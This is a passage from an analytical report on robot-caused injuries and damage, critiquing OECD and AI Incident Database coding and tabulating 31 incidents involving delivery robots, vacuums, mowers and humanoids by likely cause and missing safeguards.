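Consumer-injury data show how many people were hurt more reliably than whether a robot was involved. For example, the figure of about 10,000 American children injured by mowers each year doesn't separate robotic mowers from ride-on ones. Recall notices identify the product, but they cover only known defects.

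### Errors in machine-written entries

In the OECD's entry of 25 May 2026, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, the summary and the machine-written rationale contradict each other. The summary describes injuries involving Serve and Coco robots, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. The rationale describes humanoid robots, reports no actual harm and classifies the event as a hazard. Anyone counting incidents by that classification would miss the injuries.

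The cyclist may not belong in the entry. His injuries match those of Conor Shannon, who collided with an Avride robot in Jersey City and whose case was in the news that month. The software may have merged two stories, although another cyclist could have had the same injuries.

Chicago's broken bus shelters appear in at least two OECD entries. *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), dated 23 March, combines Chicago with a crash in Valence. *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), dated a day later, combines the Serve and Coco crashes. Entries therefore don't correspond one-to-one with crashes.

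The OECD's earlier entry also attributes the incidents to the robots' AI navigation systems. But Serve's chief executive had spoken of three sensors failing at once, and Coco partly blamed its operator. A count based on the OECD's wording would probably include misreadings that neither company described.

The monitor also covers a broad range of harms. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) treats damage to a humanoid robot itself as harm to property. By that standard, most robot falls on stage would count as incidents.

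### The published breakdown by cause

The closest thing to a published count of causes is the AI Incident Database's coding of goals, methods and failures (GMF). In GMF, "goal" means the task a system was built for, such as translation or face recognition, rather than what a user wanted. The goal labels therefore can't be used to identify incidents in which a system misread a user's goal.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how annotators code incidents. An annotator starts with the system's task, which is nearly always clear from press reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same task to infer the likely technology, and uses both to infer the likely technical failure. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential".

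They had coded 41 incidents by then, with an average of 3.78 technical causes each. About 51% of the labels were only "potential", and they note that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. The method is also partly circular, because an early wrong guess about one kind of system can influence later labels.

A July 2026 copy of AI Incident Database's *GMF* shows the most common labels:

| Known task | Incidents | Known technical failure | Incidents |
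|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 37 | Generalisation failure | 68 |
| Face recognition | 24 | Unsafe exposure or access | 47 |
| Chatbot | 18 | Lack of transparency | 42 |
| Content recommendation | 16 | Distributional bias | 39 |
| Automated content curation | 15 | Misinformation generation hazard | 36 |

The label closest to a misread situation is generalisation failure, in which software does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. But the 68 incidents cover every kind of AI system, not only robots. An incident can also have several labels, so the figures can't be treated as shares of the total. None of the labels shown corresponds to a missing sensor, a broken part or a misread goal.

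*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that a separate scheme for coding harm covered 214 incidents in 2024. The Shenzhen crash showed that such codes can hide a human error.

The press reports behind these codes rarely contain enough technical detail. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this criticism and instead use the database to study who responds after harm. Of 962 incidents, only 48 had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or the organisation using the system. Accountability was not reliably better when the responsible parties were identifiable, and many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses.

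That finding is relevant to robots because they often carry the operating company's name, which evidently does not guarantee an explanation. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects their statistics. They also write that no incident had speculative labels from experts, which is hard to reconcile with the 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor had coded by 2022.

### What a proper investigation would add

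Data are scarce even for factory robots. Winfield and colleagues searched American workplace-safety records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Another American agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Unless the agencies define such deaths differently, the searchable records miss more than half of them. Data are even harder to find outside industry, and the researchers knew of the patrol robot's collision with a toddler only because the national press reported it.

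They propose investigating such accidents with why-because analysis. Investigators collect testimony, physical evidence and logs, then work backwards from the accident. For each possible cause, they ask whether the next event would still have happened without it. They also include "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't.

In their invented example, an elderly woman named Rose falls at home and her assistance robot fails to call for help. The robot's log shows that it had been losing its connection to the home's network hub. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the request. Disinfectant used by a cleaner had almost certainly damaged its sensors as well. According to the analysis, the robot did not cause the fall, and the missing alarm had several causes.

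Why-because analysis would list both the defective battery and the technician's swap as causes of the Kiwibot fire. The four questions stop at the battery. Assigning one cause to each incident is useful for a count, but it leaves out information a company would need to prevent another fire.

Winfield and colleagues have drafted a standard for an onboard recorder that would supply much of the evidence. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the earlier paper lists camera images, motor commands, joint positions, battery level, network status, location and the software's high-level decisions as data to record. Comparing the images with the decisions would help show whether the robot misread something or failed to sense it. A delivery robot would also need to record its remote operator's commands.

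The length of the recording also matters. Winfield and colleagues note that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A 30-second recording of the Tempe incident would have missed the robot's first sudden reversal, which came minutes before it knocked Trudy Perez down.

By 2022 the project had built and tested model recorders for two robots, the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Someone would still have to read the data, and robots have no equivalent of the national agencies that investigate aviation accidents. Aviation has had such agencies for over a century, and it keeps safety investigations separate from legal claims so that people can speak openly. A robot company facing a lawsuit has a reason to withhold its logs.

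### Counting the incidents

The count below includes each incident from the earlier sections that has a known place or household, at least an approximate date, and a described harm or obstruction. Collisions with vehicles count even if nobody described the damage. The count excludes laboratory tests, near misses and falls that damaged only the robot. It includes the Kiwibot fire because the burning battery endangered people nearby. It leaves out the complaints in the Chicago petition, which are too vague to separate into events, and Germany's injured hedgehogs, because nobody knows which ones robots injured.

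The cases in this report were selected rather than randomly sampled. Many are included because someone filmed the incident, sued or spoke to a reporter, so the totals can't show what share of all robot harm comes from misreading.

Each incident has two codes for its cause. The "admitted or recorded" code is based only on what a company or organiser involved has stated or what records show. The "best-supported" code can also be based on an inference when something specific in the evidence favours one cause. Evidence is "medium" if someone involved stated the cause or several independent details agree, and "weak" if the code relies on an inference with less support. "Strong" evidence would require a published log or an independent technical inspection, and no incident has either.

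| Incident | Admitted or recorded | Best-supported | Evidence | Safeguard missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba spreads waste, Darby home, Nov 2014 | No sensing | No sensing | Medium | Unclear |
| Vacuum catches hair, Changwon, Jan 2015 | Unknown | No sensing | Weak | Yes: fast cut-off |
| Patrol robot hits toddler, Palo Alto, Jul 2016 | Unknown | Misread situation | Weak | Unclear |
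| Roomba spreads waste, Newton home, 2016 | No sensing | No sensing | Medium | Unclear |
| Robot breaks glass booth, Shenzhen, Nov 2016 | Human error | Human error | Medium | Yes: speed limit |
| Delivery robot and car collide, Tallinn, 2017 | Proxy goal | Proxy goal | Medium | Unclear |
| Kiwibot fire, Berkeley, Dec 2018 | Hardware fault | Hardware fault | Medium | Yes: battery checks |
| Robot blocks kerb ramp, Pittsburgh, Oct 2019 | Unknown | Proxy goal | Weak | Unclear |
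| Robot drives into bus wheel, Tallinn, Apr 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Chess robot breaks finger, Moscow, Jul 2022 | Unknown | No sensing | Medium | Yes: force limit |
| Car hits and drags robot, Tallinn, late 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Robot knocks down attendant, Tempe, Sep 2023 | Unknown | Misread situation | Weak | Yes: stop on contact |
| Mower cuts baby's foot, Carinthia, 2024 | Unknown | No sensing | Weak | Yes: blade guard |
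| Intruder chases dog with vacuum, Los Angeles, May 2024 | Interference | Interference | Medium | Unclear |
| Robot and cyclist collide, Austin, Sep 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Mower injures baby's hand, Austria, 2025 | Unknown | No sensing | Weak | Yes: blade guard |
| Robot blocks scooter user, West Hollywood, Sep 2025 | Unknown | Proxy goal | Weak | Unclear |
| Robot and cyclist collide, Jersey City, Oct 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
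| Humanoid kicks girl, Xiangyang, Nov 2025 | Human error | Human error | Medium | Yes: barrier |
| Robot stuck on railway, Miami, Jan 2026 | Unknown | Hardware fault | Weak | Unclear |
| Humanoid hits spectator, Chengdu, Feb 2026 | Unknown | No sensing | Weak | Yes: barrier |
| Fallen humanoid hits man's nose, China, Feb 2026 | Unknown | No sensing | Weak | Unclear |
| Humanoid hits boy, Shaanxi, Mar 2026 | Unknown | No sensing | Weak | Yes: barrier |
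| Humanoid hits boy, Linyi, Mar 2026 | No sensing | No sensing | Medium | Yes: barrier |
| Humanoid frightens woman, Macau, Mar 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Serve robot breaks shelter, Chicago, Mar 2026 | Unknown | Misread situation | Weak | Yes: low speed near shelters |
| Coco robot breaks shelter, Chicago, Mar 2026 | Human error | Human error | Medium | Yes: ban on driving through shelters |
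| Robot and truck collide, Philadelphia, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Humanoid kicks boy, Urumqi, Jun 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Yes: barrier |
| Coco robots block pavement, Chicago, Aug 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Inconclusive | Unclear |
| Robot crosses on red, Tallinn, Oct 2026 | Misread situation | Misread situation | Medium | Yes: separate check for vehicles |

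The two Roomba cases count as admitted because iRobot acknowledged the problem and described its long search for a way to detect waste. In Linyi, the rental company conceded that a robot can't stop its performance in time once it has received the instruction. Miami's code comes from OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), which attributes the incident to a hardware failure. This machine-written summary names no source, so it isn't enough for the stricter code.

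The 2017 collision in Tallinn is the most debatable case, because Starship's explanation that the robot had right of way is consistent with two causes. The software may have misread the situation by predicting that the car would stop. It may instead have followed the right-of-way rule whatever the car did, in which case its goal was a poor substitute for crossing safely.

| Cause | Admitted or recorded | Best-supported |
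|---|---|---|
| Misread situation | 1 | 4 |
| Misread goal | 0 | 0 |
| Poor proxy goal | 1 | 3 |
| No sensing | 3 | 10 |
| Human error or interference | 4 | 4 |
| Hardware fault | 1 | 2 |
| Unknown | 21 | 8 |
| Total | 31 | 31 |

The robot misread something in one of 31 incidents under the stricter code and in four under the looser one. The evidence for three of those four is weak. These low counts don't show that misreading is rare, because the four questions tend to undercount it.

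The eight incidents whose causes remain unknown could raise the total considerably. Five are collisions between delivery robots and cyclists or vehicles, which could plausibly have resulted from a misreading, a blocked view, a sensor fault or an operator's mistake. If all five were misreadings, the looser total would be nine.

At least 15 incidents had a missing or weak safeguard. One of these has an unknown cause, and the rest fall under four of the causes. No incident has a plain "no" in the table's column for missing or weak safeguards, partly because safeguards that work tend to prevent incidents.

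### How the definitions change the answer

| Counting rule | Misreadings, admitted or recorded | Misreadings, best-supported |
|---|---|---|
| As coded above | 1 of 31 | 4 of 31 |
| Lack of sensing also counts | 4 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Poor proxy goals count as misread goals | 2 of 31 | 7 of 31 |
| Both of these count | 5 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Eight recalls added | 1 of 39 | 4 of 39 |
| 60 American recall reports added instead | 1 of 91 | 4 of 91 |

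The number of incidents attributed to misreading changes most when it includes those in which the robot lacked the necessary sensors. Under the looser code, misreading then accounts for 14 of the 23 incidents with a cause, instead of four. People often describe a lack of sensing as misreading, as when newspapers wrote that a vacuum had mistaken a woman's hair for dust. But better recognition software would not have helped a Roomba that had only a bumper and cliff sensors.

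Counting proxy goals as misread goals turns zero into three, but only by treating a designer's choice as the machine's mistake.

Recalls have the opposite effect, since six of the eight robot recalls described earlier involve hardware faults, one human error and one a missing safeguard. Counting the 60 individual American reports instead makes hardware faults the largest group, with 44 of 91 entries. This reflects the legal duty to report defects as much as the robots themselves.

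Counting people instead of incidents raises misreading's share the most. The reports describe injuries to up to 23 people, up to 11 of whom were hurt in incidents coded as misreadings, including as many as nine who fell on one bus in Tallinn. These counts exclude the woman frightened in Macau and the Austin cyclist, whose injuries the reports don't describe.

### Who was hurt, what warned of it and who explained it

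Eight incidents injured a child. Under the looser coding, five involved a lack of sensing, one a misreading and one human error, while the cause of the Urumqi incident is unknown. Most of the children were within reach of a mower, chess arm or dancing humanoid that couldn't respond to them.

All four misreadings involve patrol or delivery robots, partly because only a robot that interprets its surroundings can misread them. The victims were passers-by or bus passengers who had not chosen to use or watch a robot, so telling customers to be careful would not have protected them.

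Many of the incidents followed a warning, but it often came from a different owner or company. Kramnik had to pull his hand away from the chess robot 12 years before it broke the boy's finger. Mowers tested by Stiftung Warentest drove over dummy feet six years before the accident in Carinthia. Serve's robot broke a bus shelter two days before Coco's did. Humanoids had hit spectators at four other Chinese shows before the Urumqi kick. In Tempe the warning came only minutes before the incident, and nobody is known to have been watching for it.

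Companies or organisers involved in the incidents explained what happened in all ten cases with an admitted cause, although journalists had also investigated the vacuum intrusions. In five of the ten, they blamed people's actions: those of Coco's operator, the museum's operator, an exhibitor's employee in Shenzhen, Kiwi's technician and the intruders who took over Ecovacs vacuums.

Those explanations may be true, but blaming one operator is usually cheaper than admitting a defect in every robot of the same model. No regulator or independent engineer has published a technical finding on any of the 31 incidents.
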